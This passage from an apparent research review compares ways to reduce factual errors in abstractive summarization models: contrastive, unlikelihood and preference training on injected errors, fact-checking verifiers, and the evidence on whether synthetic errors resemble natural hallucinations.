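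Three human judges also compared summaries from BART trained with CLIFF with those from ordinarily trained BART, using 100 articles per dataset. When CLIFF used low-confidence outputs as negatives, the judges rated its XSum summaries more factually consistent in 31.3% of cases, less consistent in 7.0% and equal in the rest. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 20.0% more consistent and 2.3% less consistent. The judges' agreement on factual consistency was 0.62 on XSum and 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on informativeness was only about 0.33 on both datasets.

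### Why the metric barely moved

A one-sentence summary cannot answer most questions about an article, so half of QuestEval stays low even when the sentence is accurate. Suppose the article answers 60% of the questions drawn from the summary, and the summary answers 20% of those drawn from the article. If corrections raise the first figure to 65%, the harmonic mean rises only from 0.300 to 0.306. QuestEval also averages over all summaries, including the many in which the judges saw no difference. It is also noisy. On XSum, its correlation with the share of tokens inside errors was −0.43, where a perfect metric would score −1.

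The human comparison probably exaggerates the gain. The judges saw the ordinary model's summary with its errors highlighted, so corrections were easier to spot than new errors. This bias affects every system in the study, so comparisons between systems are more reliable than the 31.3% figure. The judges could also use Wikipedia to confirm a statement, so their ratings mix faithfulness with factuality.

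A separate team, Wang, Ladhak and colleagues (2022), found a smaller effect in *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents*. They trained BART with CLIFF's method and had crowd workers judge whether the article supported each summary. On XSum, the workers accepted 68% of CLIFF's summaries and 64% of those from ordinary training. On WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, they accepted 83% of CLIFF's summaries and 87% of the others, although QuestEval was higher with CLIFF (36.20, against 35.52). Each test used only about 100 summaries, so neither difference is reliable alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that CLIFF mostly fixes wrong names and that how-to articles contain few names.

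### Which negatives worked best

Cao and Wang used the same negatives in contrastive and unlikelihood training. These are the QuestEval scores on XSum, where ordinary training scored 33.09 with BART and 32.50 with PEGASUS:

| Negatives | BART, contrastive | BART, unlikelihood | PEGASUS, contrastive | PEGASUS, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | – | 32.64 | – |
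| FactCC's rule-based errors | 33.15 | 32.93 | 32.96 | 32.79 |
| Same-type entity swaps | 33.30 | 32.90 | 33.09 | 32.88 |
| Blank-filling, entities | 33.32 | 33.21 | 33.09 | 33.04 |
| Blank-filling, relations | 33.35 | 33.18 | 33.06 | 33.08 |
| Regeneration from an entity | 33.15 | 32.41 | 33.09 | 32.89 |
| Regeneration from a relation | 33.22 | 30.86 | 33.16 | 32.91 |
| Low-confidence outputs | 33.35 | 32.01 | 33.21 | 31.66 |

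In contrastive training, the model's own low-confidence outputs were the best negative examples for PEGASUS and tied for best for BART. Relation edits beat the matching entity edits in six of eight comparisons across both models and datasets, but mostly by less than 0.1. Replacing entities with others of the same type beat FactCC's cruder errors in all four comparisons.

Summaries of other articles serve as a control to test whether the negatives need to contain factual errors or whether any contrast would do. On XSum, the errors seem to matter. With PEGASUS, all seven kinds of erroneous negatives improved QuestEval scores significantly, and the control did not. Judges of BART's summaries preferred the control to ordinary training in 21.7% of cases, compared with 31.3% for low-confidence outputs, and they also rated the control worse than ordinary training more often. On CNN/DailyMail, however,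 judges preferred the control in 20.7% of cases and rated it worse in 2.3%, almost exactly the same as for low-confidence outputs, so they detected no added benefit from the factual errors.

One possible reason is that many of the low-confidence outputs were correct. Cao and Wang chose the confidence threshold that best identified summaries with errors in their annotated data. Its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 74 out of 100 on XSum but only 40 on CNN/DailyMail. Even on XSum, Wang and colleagues' crowd workers judged 60% of these negatives faithful, nearly the same share as for ordinary summaries. These workers were probably lenient, since Cao and Wang's annotators found extrinsic errors in most of BART's XSum summaries.

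Wang and colleagues made cleaner negatives by having one model expand the reference summary into a fake article and another summarize that article. The workers judged only 19% of the resulting summaries on XSum faithful. Yet a model trained with CLIFF's loss scored slightly lower on QuestEval with these negatives than with CLIFF's own, 45.33 against 45.48. Wang and colleagues suspect that the loss is sensitive to the number of negatives, and they made only one per article. Their own method trains the model to write both faithful and unfaithful summaries, with a label in front of the article indicating which kind to write. After training, they always use the "faithful" label. On XSum, the workers accepted 68% of this method's summaries, the same as for CLIFF.

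Combining strategies helped a little. Cao and Wang added each type of edited summary to the low-confidence outputs and retrained BART. The best combination scored 33.40 on XSum, up 0.05 from the best single strategy. On CNN/DailyMail, adding entity swaps raised the score from 51.05 to 51.32. Entity swaps are easy to make and introduce intrinsic errors, which may help because the model's own outputs contain mostly extrinsic ones.

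### Contrastive against unlikelihood training

Contrastive training scored higher than unlikelihood training in 12 of 14 comparisons with BART across the two datasets, and in 11 of 14 with PEGASUS. Many of the differences were small, but unlikelihood training sometimes lowered scores considerably. With regenerated relations as negatives, BART's XSum score fell from 33.09 to 30.86. With low-confidence outputs, the ROUGE-L score for word overlap fell from 37.14 to 32.04. This is probably because Cao and Wang's version penalizes every token of the negative, including the many that are correct. Still, unlikelihood training beat ordinary training for six of the seven kinds of negatives with PEGASUS on XSum.

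The judges also recorded how each system fixed the ordinary model's errors. Contrastive models replaced wrong details with correct ones more often than the unlikelihood model did, so they didn't avoid errors only by leaving details out. In a summary about a politician's tweet, the ordinary model expanded "UDR" as "Ulster Unionist Party", while a contrastive model correctly wrote "Ulster Defence Regiment".

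### FactCC as a metric and a reranker

FactCC, the verifier trained on rule-based errors, predicted these results poorly. On XSum, its scores had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the share of tokens that annotators found erroneous, while ROUGE-L, which was not designed to detect errors, reached −0.13. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation was −0.13 for FactCC and −0.33 for QuestEval.

Cao and Wang also used FactCC as a reranker. The ordinary model generates several candidate summaries for each article, and the reranker keeps the one with the highest FactCC score. With BART on XSum, this raised the average FactCC score from 23.92 to 38.45, but QuestEval fell from 33.09 to 32.95. The pattern was the same with PEGASUS. When Cao and Wang read the summaries, they found that reranking could select candidates that contained peculiar words and scored highly on FactCC but were no more factual.

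Their own judges were more favorable to reranking. On XSum, they rated the reranked summaries more consistent than the ordinary ones in 23.7% of cases and less consistent in 4.7%, so FactCC may be somewhat useful for choosing between candidates. But the size of a gain in FactCC score is misleading. Reranking raised the score by 14.5 points and CLIFF with low-confidence outputs raised it by only 1.6, yet the judges preferred CLIFF's summaries more often. On CNN/DailyMail, 94.7% of the comparisons between reranked and ordinary summaries were ties.

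*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), which includes CLIFF as a baseline, runs a similar risk because it uses the same entailment classifier as the reward and as an evaluation metric, and also to label data for the baselines. The classifier was trained on a general entailment dataset instead of rule-based errors in summaries.

### Swapping names after generation

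Entity swaps can also correct a finished summary. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) create alternative summaries by replacing names and numbers that are missing from the article with others of the same type that appear in it. A classifier then scores the original and all the alternatives, and the method keeps the one with the highest score. In one example, BART wrote that Ban Ki-moon was elected to a second term as UN Secretary-General in 2007, and the method changed the date to 21 June 2011, which was in the article.

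The classifier learns from correct summaries paired with entity-swapped versions. Its loss penalizes it for labelling either one wrongly and for failing to score the correct one higher by a set margin. In a sample of 500 XSum reference summaries, annotators had found that 73.1% contained information that was not in the article, so Chen and colleagues train only on references whose names and numbers all appear in the article, a filter that CLIFF does not use.

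The method changed 13.3% of BART's XSum summaries. Two experts rated 95 of the changed summaries before and after:

| Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Among the summaries the method changed, the share that were faithful more than doubled, but many extrinsic errors became intrinsic ones. Across all of BART's summaries, including the unchanged ones, the gain was about 5 percentage points. The method cannot delete an unsupported detail or rewrite a sentence, so it does badly when the article contains no correct replacement. In one summary, it changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87, which was correct, to 39.

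### CO2Sum's two losses

Liu and colleagues build the comparison into training instead, with one loss for the encoder, which reads the article, and one for the decoder, which writes the summary. The encoder loss pulls the article's vector towards that of the correct summary and away from that of the corrupted one. Because it compares summaries with the article, it doesn't need a second correct summary as CLIFF does. The decoder loss works on probabilities:

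$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dec}} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \eta + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the article, $y^+$ is the correct summary, $y^-$ is the corrupted one, $R$ is the set of positions where a word was replaced, and $\eta$ is the required margin. Suppose $\eta$ is 1, the correct word "approved" has log-probability −0.5, and its replacement "rejected" has −1.2. The loss is $1 - 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$. If the log-probability of "rejected" falls to −1.5, the loss is zero and no longer changes the model.

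Liu and colleagues' margin loss ignores the words that the original and corrupted summaries share, unlike Cao and Wang's unlikelihood loss. Liu and colleagues tested it on CNN/DailyMail using QAGS, a metric that generates questions only from the summary and answers them from the article. Ordinary training scored 70.15, a margin loss over all positions scored 71.57, and the loss restricted to replaced words scored 73.22. The score also depended on which replacements were used. Training with random replacements scored 70.72, with replaced names 72.17, and with Liu and colleagues' own method 72.82, or 73.22 when new replacements were generated throughout training.

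With both losses together, BART's results were:

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, ordinary | CNN/DailyMail, CO2Sum | XSum, ordinary | XSum, CO2Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 70.15 | 73.87 | 13.19 | 13.48 |
| QuestEval | 30.68 | 30.73 | 15.57 | 16.86 |
| Matching facts, fixed relation types | 54.89 | 58.18 | 2.75 | 3.31 |
| Matching facts, free wording | 41.94 | 49.72 | 2.71 | 4.34 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.83 | 40.53 | 34.63 | 31.43 |

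The "matching facts" metrics extract subject–relation–object statements from the summary and check how many also appear in the article. On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS rose by 3.7 points but QuestEval by only 0.05 for the same summaries, which is consistent with QuestEval's questions about the rest of the article hiding improvements. But copying more of the article's wording could also raise QAGS and the fact-matching scores. Liu and colleagues did not measure copying or run a human evaluation, so their evidence for fewer errors is weaker than CLIFF's.

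### What preference tuning kept

A later contrastive method is close to preference tuning. In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a summarizer on its own candidate summaries instead of injecting errors. They rank several candidates for each article with a factuality metric and train the model to give higher-ranked candidates higher probability, with a wider margin for a larger gap in rank. They compared this with the same training based on ROUGE rankings, using only 1,000 training articles per dataset. An expert judged 50% to 51% of the XSum summaries fully supported after training on factuality metrics, against 38% with ROUGE. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 99% and 76%. The expert did not rate summaries from an ordinarily trained model, so part of the difference could come from ROUGE rankings making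 summaries worse.

DPO also compares a better text with a worse one. Unlike CLIFF, which compares internal vectors, it works on probabilities, as do CO2Sum's decoder loss and Chern and colleagues' ranking loss. DPO's pressure to separate the two texts weakens as the margin grows but, unlike the pressure from those two losses, never stops completely.

Feng, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared several losses on three models of about 7 billion parameters. The training summaries came from language models, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 labelled each sentence as consistent or not, so the errors were natural. The same two models then graded the results. Averaged over the three summarizers and both graders, the consistency scores were:

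| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.73 |
| Contrastive | 0.74 |
| Correct summaries only | 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.80 |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 0.84 |

The older losses did no better than training on correct summaries alone. This does not test CLIFF directly, because the contrastive loss was different and the negatives were not edited references. The labels were also imperfect, with a balanced accuracy of 76.7% on 160 human-labeled summaries (guessing gives 50%), so differences of a few points may not be real.

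Feng and colleagues' own method still uses unlikelihood training, but in a narrower form. They give the model one instruction to stay faithful to the article and another to draw on its imagination, much like Wang and colleagues' labels. An unlikelihood penalty, with a weight of only 0.05, discourages erroneous sentences under the first instruction and correct ones under the second, so the correct sentences in a flawed summary incur no penalty under the faithful instruction.

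Later summarization work has also used DPO with automatic feedback, including *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024). *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several metrics to rank the summaries in each pair. This should make training less dependent on the flaws of any one metric, such as FactCC's bias toward odd wording, but it cannot remove mistakes that the metrics share.

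## Do injected errors resemble the errors models make?

Injected errors only partly resemble the errors models make naturally, and the degree of resemblance depends on both the dataset and the injection method. Researchers usually test this by training a verifier on injected errors and checking whether it also detects natural ones. Most of these verifiers are small, and the results are only indirect evidence about summarizers trained against the same errors.

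### Errors on XSum and CNN/DailyMail

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett sort errors by the part of the sentence that is wrong. These hand-written examples apply their categories to the Ebola article:

| Error type | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Entity (wrong name, date or quantity) | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. | NASA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
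| Event (false claim about what happened or who did it) | The FDA ran the clinical trials of the Ebola vaccine. | The FDA held a press conference about the Ebola vaccine. |
| Noun phrase (wrong description of a thing) | The FDA approved a possible Ebola vaccine in 2019. | The FDA approved the first oral Ebola vaccine in 2019. |

A fourth category covers ungrammatical, repetitive or thoroughly garbled text. The categories are somewhat subjective. On 50 summaries that both researchers annotated, they agreed 74% of the time on which words were errors. When they agreed, they chose the same category 84% of the time.

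Goyal and Durrett annotated 100 XSum summaries by BART and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by ten different models. On XSum, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of summaries contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic and concerned events. These errors typically arose when a model shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary placed two boys "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Every name in that sentence is correct, but the sentence connects them wrongly.

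The researchers compared these with errors from two injection methods. The first applied FactCC's rules. The second had a paraphrasing model rewrite the reference summary, took its tenth-best version, and treated any new information in it as an error. Neither method's errors matched the natural ones. For example, FactCC's rules produced intrinsic event errors almost entirely by swapping pronouns.

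### Verifiers trained on injected errors

Goyal and Durrett then trained three designs of verifier, each with 110 million parameters, on 40,000 to 50,000 examples from each injection method. For comparison, they also trained them on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the errors. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three designs (guessing gives 50%):

| Training data | New errors injected the same way | Natural errors |
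|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, FactCC's rules | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| CNN/DailyMail, paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| XSum, FactCC's rules | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| XSum, paraphrases | 96–98% | 52–54% |
| XSum, human annotations | – | 66–79% |

Verifiers trained on injected errors were nearly perfect at detecting other injected errors, but on XSum they were barely better than chance at detecting natural ones. This fits CLIFF's finding that FactCC's scores had almost no correlation with the errors in XSum summaries.

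The human annotations helped most when the verifier was trained on the location of each error. The best design checks every grammatical link between two words, such as the one between "rejected" and "vaccine". It reached 79% when trained on the marked words, compared with 66% for a design trained only on a label for the whole summary. The locations of injected errors are already known, so natural errors lose part of their advantage if nobody marks where they occur.

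Training on natural errors can also fail to transfer to another dataset. The best verifier trained on human annotations from XSum scored 56% on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 77% for a verifier trained on injected errors from CNN/DailyMail. Within XSum, annotations of some summarizers worked about as well on a summarizer they didn't cover. These older models all learned from the same references, and the dataset seems to have shaped their errors more than the choice of model did.

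The reference summaries are probably the reason. Models trained on XSum's references learn to add details, while models trained on CNN/DailyMail's learn to compress the article, and sometimes connect the wrong facts when they do. A verifier trained on swaps within the article gets few examples of invented details labelled as errors, so it is unprepared for XSum. A verifier trained on XSum can do well by flagging words that are missing from the article, but this helps little when every word in the error appears in the article.

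A second problem is that XSum's references contain unsupported details but injection methods label them correct, so the verifier learns to accept the kind of error that XSum summarizers make most often. Goyal and Durrett addressed this by using their best verifier to find unsupported words in the references and leaving those words out of the summarizer's training loss. Seven annotators judged the summaries of 50 articles, and the average share of votes for "factual" rose from 37% with ordinary training to 47% with this method.

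### Where natural errors come from

A swap changes one detail in a sentence that a person wrote and leaves the rest correct. Natural errors can affect a whole clause. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on an article about a firetruck that sank into a waterlogged sinkhole after its crew went to check reports of flooding. A summarization model wrote that a firefighter had rescued the truck, "causing extensive flooding". This credits one person with the work of several crews and presents the flooding that the crew went to check as a result of the accident. For the same article, an automatic edit changed "swallowed by sinkhole" to "swallowed by water", which is arguably still true.

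Models also blend separate facts. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), language models answered questions from retrieved passages. One passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". A number swap could produce this error by chance, but most swaps would produce a combination that no reader of the passage would arrive at.

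Models also introduce errors when they draw on background knowledge. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, examined 2,838 names, dates and numbers in BART's XSum summaries. About 15.5% were true but missing from the article, and 14.8% were missing from the article and either false or impossible to confirm. One summary correctly identified "Mr Juncker" as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The model adds true and false details in the same way, so a false one usually fits the context. Only 1.9% were intrinsic errors, in which the model misused a name or number from the article, so swapping names or numbers within the article imitates a kind of error that is rare in this dataset.

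False details also tend to appear where the model is unsure. Cao, Dong and Cheung estimated the probability of each name with and without the article. They reasoned that the article should raise the probability of a supported name but make little difference to a false one. A simple classifier that used these two probabilities and whether the name appeared in the article judged factuality correctly for 91% of names. Checking only whether the name appeared was correct for 81%. But an injected error can fall anywhere, including places where the model is almost certain of the right word. If a summarizer gives "2019" a probability of 0.96, a negative example with a different year shows it a mistake it would rarely make.

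### Minimal edits by people

In *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers made 889 small edits to CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, each meant to add exactly one error. The researchers requested a specific type of error, such as a wrong predicate or a wrong time or place, for 693 of the edits and let the workers choose the type for the other 196. In 16% of the 693 edits, the error was of a different type from the one requested.

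The researchers used the edits to test twelve automatic metrics in two ways. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the edited summary a lower score than the original. ROC AUC is the chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, which may come from a different article. Guessing gives 50% on both. These are the results for five of the metrics:

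| Metric | Consistency, requested | ROC AUC, requested | Consistency, freestyle | ROC AUC, freestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% | 93.4% | 57.4% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% | 85.7% | 71.2% |
| QuestEval | 78.6% | 62.0% | 75.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 53.2% | 68.9% | 54.0% |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 57.2% | 48.0% | 51.5% |

BARTScore nearly always ranked a pair correctly, but its scores varied so much between articles that no single threshold could separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. It could therefore order the two texts in a preference pair, but it would be a poor filter for individual summaries. FactCC did little better than guessing, although it was trained on small edits to sentences from the same news articles. So a verifier trained on errors injected in one way can fail on errors injected in another way, as well as on natural errors.

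Almost every metric had lower consistency on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones, probably because intrinsic errors take their wording from the article. Freestyle edits could be especially subtle. One worker changed the "communal" elevator shaft that burglars had used to a "private" one, and only four of the twelve metrics ranked the pair correctly. Nine metrics ranked the pair correctly when another worker responded to a request by changing the elevator shaft to a staircase.

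Ma and colleagues conclude in *BUMP* that human edits are harder to detect than model errors. Most metrics reach a ROC AUC of 70% to 84% on natural summaries from CNN/DailyMail. Part of the difference in difficulty may come from the benchmark's design, since each unfaithful text in it is nearly identical to a faithful one, while a model's summary can contain several errors. A BART summarizer also assigned the edited summaries a lower probability than its own outputs. But BART's search procedure favors highly probable text, so even a correct human summary would usually score lower. The comparison therefore shows that edited references differ from what the model writes, but not how much of the difference is due to the error.

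### Labelling real summaries instead

Gekhman and colleagues used summaries written by models instead of edited ones. They trained five summarizers of different sizes on XSum, had them summarize CNN/DailyMail articles, and used FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This gave about 1.4 million examples. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as inconsistent and 14% of the largest model's, so the data include errors from both weak and strong summarizers. Human experts checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 89.

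Adding these data to ANLI, a general entailment dataset, raised an 11-billion-parameter verifier's average ROC AUC from 82.7% to 87.8% on five collections of human-labelled summaries. FLAN-PaLM scored 84.9%.

To compare this method with injection, the researchers took 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and added them to ANLI. FactEdit is another system that blanks out phrases and fills them in, and DocNLI's summary data use word and entity replacements. The ROC AUC scores were:

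| Training data | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries | All five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| With FactEdit | 83.0% | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| With DocNLI | 80.6% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| With FactCC | 84.2% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| With Falsesum | 87.8% | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| With TrueTeacher | 87.9% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

Falsesum's injected errors were as useful as natural ones on CNN/DailyMail but lowered the score on XSum by almost ten points. Gekhman and colleagues attribute TrueTeacher's advantage on XSum to the variety of real summaries. However, TrueTeacher's summarizers had trained on XSum, so its data contained summaries in that style, while the other methods' data did not.

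TrueTeacher's advantage came from its more reliable labels as well as its natural errors. Relabeling Falsesum's edited summaries with FLAN-PaLM raised the overall score from 80.8% to 85.3%. Keeping TrueTeacher's summaries but making their labels as unreliable as Falsesum's gave a score of 85.5%. Better labels or natural errors alone therefore closed most of the gap. Injected errors perform poorly in part because many edits don't create an error, and a verifier can correct those labels without changing the text.

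### Where injected errors work well

Training on injected errors transferred well to organic ones in the study by Chang and colleagues, who created errors by removing arguments from the source instead of editing the response. Their 62-billion-parameter classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.998 on these synthetic hallucinations and 0.953 on organic ones, which were complete arguments that the chatbot had invented without prompting. Given a random erroneous response and a random correct one, it ranked them in the wrong order about once in 500 comparisons for synthetic errors and once in 21 for organic ones. When the researchers paraphrased the arguments so that simple copying was less useful, the synthetic score fell slightly to 0.977.

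This transfer is probably better because the chatbot wrote the responses in both cases, so their style did not differ, and because both kinds of error consist of a whole argument without support in the source. The lower score of 0.851 on partial and ambiguous errors suggests that the second reason matters. Increasing the number of training examples from 70 to 503 also raised the classifier's score on complete invented arguments from 0.789 to 0.953. Adding 70 examples of organic errors then lowered that score to 0.920, but raised the score for detecting arguments that the chatbot had left out, from 0.905 to 0.956.

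Small injected errors can also teach a verifier distinctions that it would otherwise miss. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, examined AlignScore, a verifier trained on 4.7 million examples from more than 30 datasets. AlignScore gave a correct sentence about Archduchess Marie Louise a score of 0.99 out of 1, and 0.97 when her name was misspelled as "Mari Louze". Yet removing the comma from "2,000 ft" in another correct sentence lowered its score from 0.98 to 0.02.

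The researchers had a language model alter one or two letters in names, change some numbers and reword others without changing their value. They trained two versions of a new verifier, one with about 40,000 of these examples and one without. Adding the examples raised the ROC AUC from 64.0% to 84.8% on altered names and from 88.0% to 91.8% on numbers. The test examples came from the same procedure, so these gains don't show that the verifier is better at finding natural errors. On four general benchmarks, the average rose only from 82.3% to 83.1%. The altered examples are therefore useful in a verifier's training data, but they cannot replace examples of other errors.

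### Newer data and prompted corruption

*RAGTruth* provides a much larger sample of natural errors. Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered questions, summarized news and described businesses from structured data. Annotators found hallucinations in 43% of the responses. They labelled each hallucination as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. Baseless information was clearly more common than conflicts.

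The size of the difference depends on whether one counts responses or the amount of text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined three models' responses in *RAGTruth*. By its counts, about 45% of responses contained baseless information and 33% contained a conflict. But baseless information made up at least a tenth of the text in 17% of responses, while conflicts did so in only 8%. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts characters in part of the same data, and baseless information accounts for about 83% of the hallucinated text. Conflicts are fairly common but short, like swaps, while baseless information runs longer. The same study's detector found 76% of evident baseless text but only 16% of evident conflicts, which is another reason to keep swaps in the training data.

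The original annotators also missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 2,675 of the responses and found 1.68 times more hallucinations than the original annotators had marked. It also cites RAGTruth++, an earlier recheck of 408 responses in which two independent annotators raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Because the first annotators overlooked them, the missed errors are probably subtler than average, and the original labels may understate how often models make subtle errors.

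Language models can write subtle errors on request, such as unsupported inferences, so prompting them has at least widened the range of injected errors. Prompting also remains attractive because natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to annotate, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) notes. The evidence that the resulting errors are realistic is mixed. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had added to reviews of scientific papers. The scores changed little when other language models injected the test errors, so the detectors did not depend much on patterns specific to one model's errors. On 1,161 authentic reviews, a detector found all 20 real errors but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the error-free cases, which would be about 250 false alarms, more than twelve for every real error. The real errors were reviewers' mistakes, so the test is little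 evidence about errors in model-written summaries.

*HALLMARK* (2026) compared invented citations with real-world false ones. For six of nine types, it found no significant difference in title length, number of authors or year. However, it had only about 5 to 20 real-world examples per type, too few to establish that the invented and real-world citations are equivalent.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that success on synthetic errors does not necessarily transfer to natural ones. As a compromise between the two, they describe withholding information that the model needs and letting it make its own mistakes. *SCOPE* does something similar by mixing in a model that cannot see the source. But the resulting errors overrepresent cases in which information is missing.

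Prompted corruption has probably made the types of injected error more like those models make, but none of these studies compares its output with the errors of the strongest current models. Even a close match may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained a model on about 100,000 incorrect steps in multiplication problems. These included nearly all the errors in a sample of 100 of the model's own wrong solutions, but the model still did not learn to correct its own mistakes.

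## Does preference tuning on injected errors reduce hallucination?

Preference tuning on injected errors usually reduces hallucination, but the effect ranges from a fivefold drop to no measurable change. Most of the evidence comes from four studies published between 2024 and 2026. All four trained models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, mainly with DPO, and used automatic judges for most of the grading. Their main results are not comparable because they differ in what they count as an error and in what they compare the trained models with.

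### Corrupting a good summary or correcting a poor one

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs in two ways to train models that write patients' discharge instructions from clinical notes. In the first, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 read the note and a good reference summary, listed a few edits that would corrupt the summary, and applied them to produce the rejected text. In the second, the same GPT models corrected a poor summary written by a small fine-tuned model, and the corrected version became the chosen text and the original the rejected one.

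The study uses "hallucination" more broadly than most. The corruption prompt contains instructions for two kinds of edit: omitting something that matters for diagnosis or treatment, and adding something from the note that doesn't. In one example, the reference lists chest pain, shortness of breath and palpitations among the symptoms for which the patient should seek help. GPT-4 deleted "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" and added "blood loss anemia", a condition the patient had had. A doctor counted the deletion of "shortness of breath" as a hallucination because the patient might ignore the symptom, but did not count the added anemia.

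Three annotators with medical training checked the edits for ten notes and judged that 72% of GPT-4's omissions and 35% of its additions did the intended damage. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Mishra, Yao and colleagues, reports that omissions made up about 85% of the damaging edits. So these experiments train models mostly to avoid incomplete summaries and only partly to avoid false ones.

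Mishra and colleagues compared DPO with SALT, a loss designed for small edits. SALT aligns the two summaries word by word and treats shared and altered words differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\alpha_1 \sum_{t \in S} \log \pi_\theta(t) \;-\; \alpha_2 \sum_{t \in C} \log \pi_\theta(t) \;-\; \alpha_3 \sum_{t \in R} \log\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(t)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens that the two summaries share, $C$ the tokens found only in the chosen one and $R$ the tokens found only in the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ in its context, and the three weights $\alpha$ set the balance between the terms. (The published formula has the opposite sign on the last term, which would reward the rejected words, but this is presumably a misprint because the accompanying text describes discouraging them.) SALT is ordinary training plus an unlikelihood penalty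 on the altered words only. Penalizing correct words hurt unlikelihood training in the CLIFF experiments, and SALT avoids this. Unlike DPO, it also directly trains the model to give the chosen text high probability.

The researchers trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on 5,000 notes and tested them on 128. With GPT-4's corrupted summaries as the rejected texts, the results were:

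| Model and training | ROUGE-L | Medical terms shared with the reference (F1) | GPT-4's factuality grade (1–10) | Human preference over ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.51 | 31.83 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2, DPO | 37.35 | 34.76 | 4.42 | 78% |
| GPT-2, SALT | 38.55 | 36.47 | 4.60 | 72% |
| Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning | 38.03 | 35.47 | 6.48 | – |
| Llama 2, DPO | 40.47 | 36.82 | 6.71 | 60% |
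| Llama 2, SALT | 40.50 | 37.51 | 6.82 | 74% |

All the automatic scores improved, and SALT scored slightly higher than DPO. With GPT-3.5's edits, the gains were smaller, and people preferred GPT-2 trained with SALT to the ordinary model in only 44% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 rewrote far more of each summary than GPT-4 did. The ROUGE-L overlap between the reference and its corrupted version was 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.84 for GPT-4. When so much of a summary changes, many of the words SALT penalizes are harmless rewordings.

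Training on corrected versions of poor summaries helped GPT-2 but harmed Llama 2. With GPT-4's corrections, Llama 2's ROUGE-L fell from 38.03 to 34.92 with DPO and 34.70 with SALT, and its medical-term score fell from 35.47 to 32.95 with DPO and 32.04 with SALT. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the corrected summaries were too simple to help Llama 2 because they were edited from a weaker model's output.

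The corrections may not have been improvements either. The annotators preferred GPT-4's corrected summary to the original only 27% of the time, so by their judgment most of these pairs used the wrong text as the chosen one. They preferred a corrupted summary to the reference only 7% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using good chosen texts than for using corruption.

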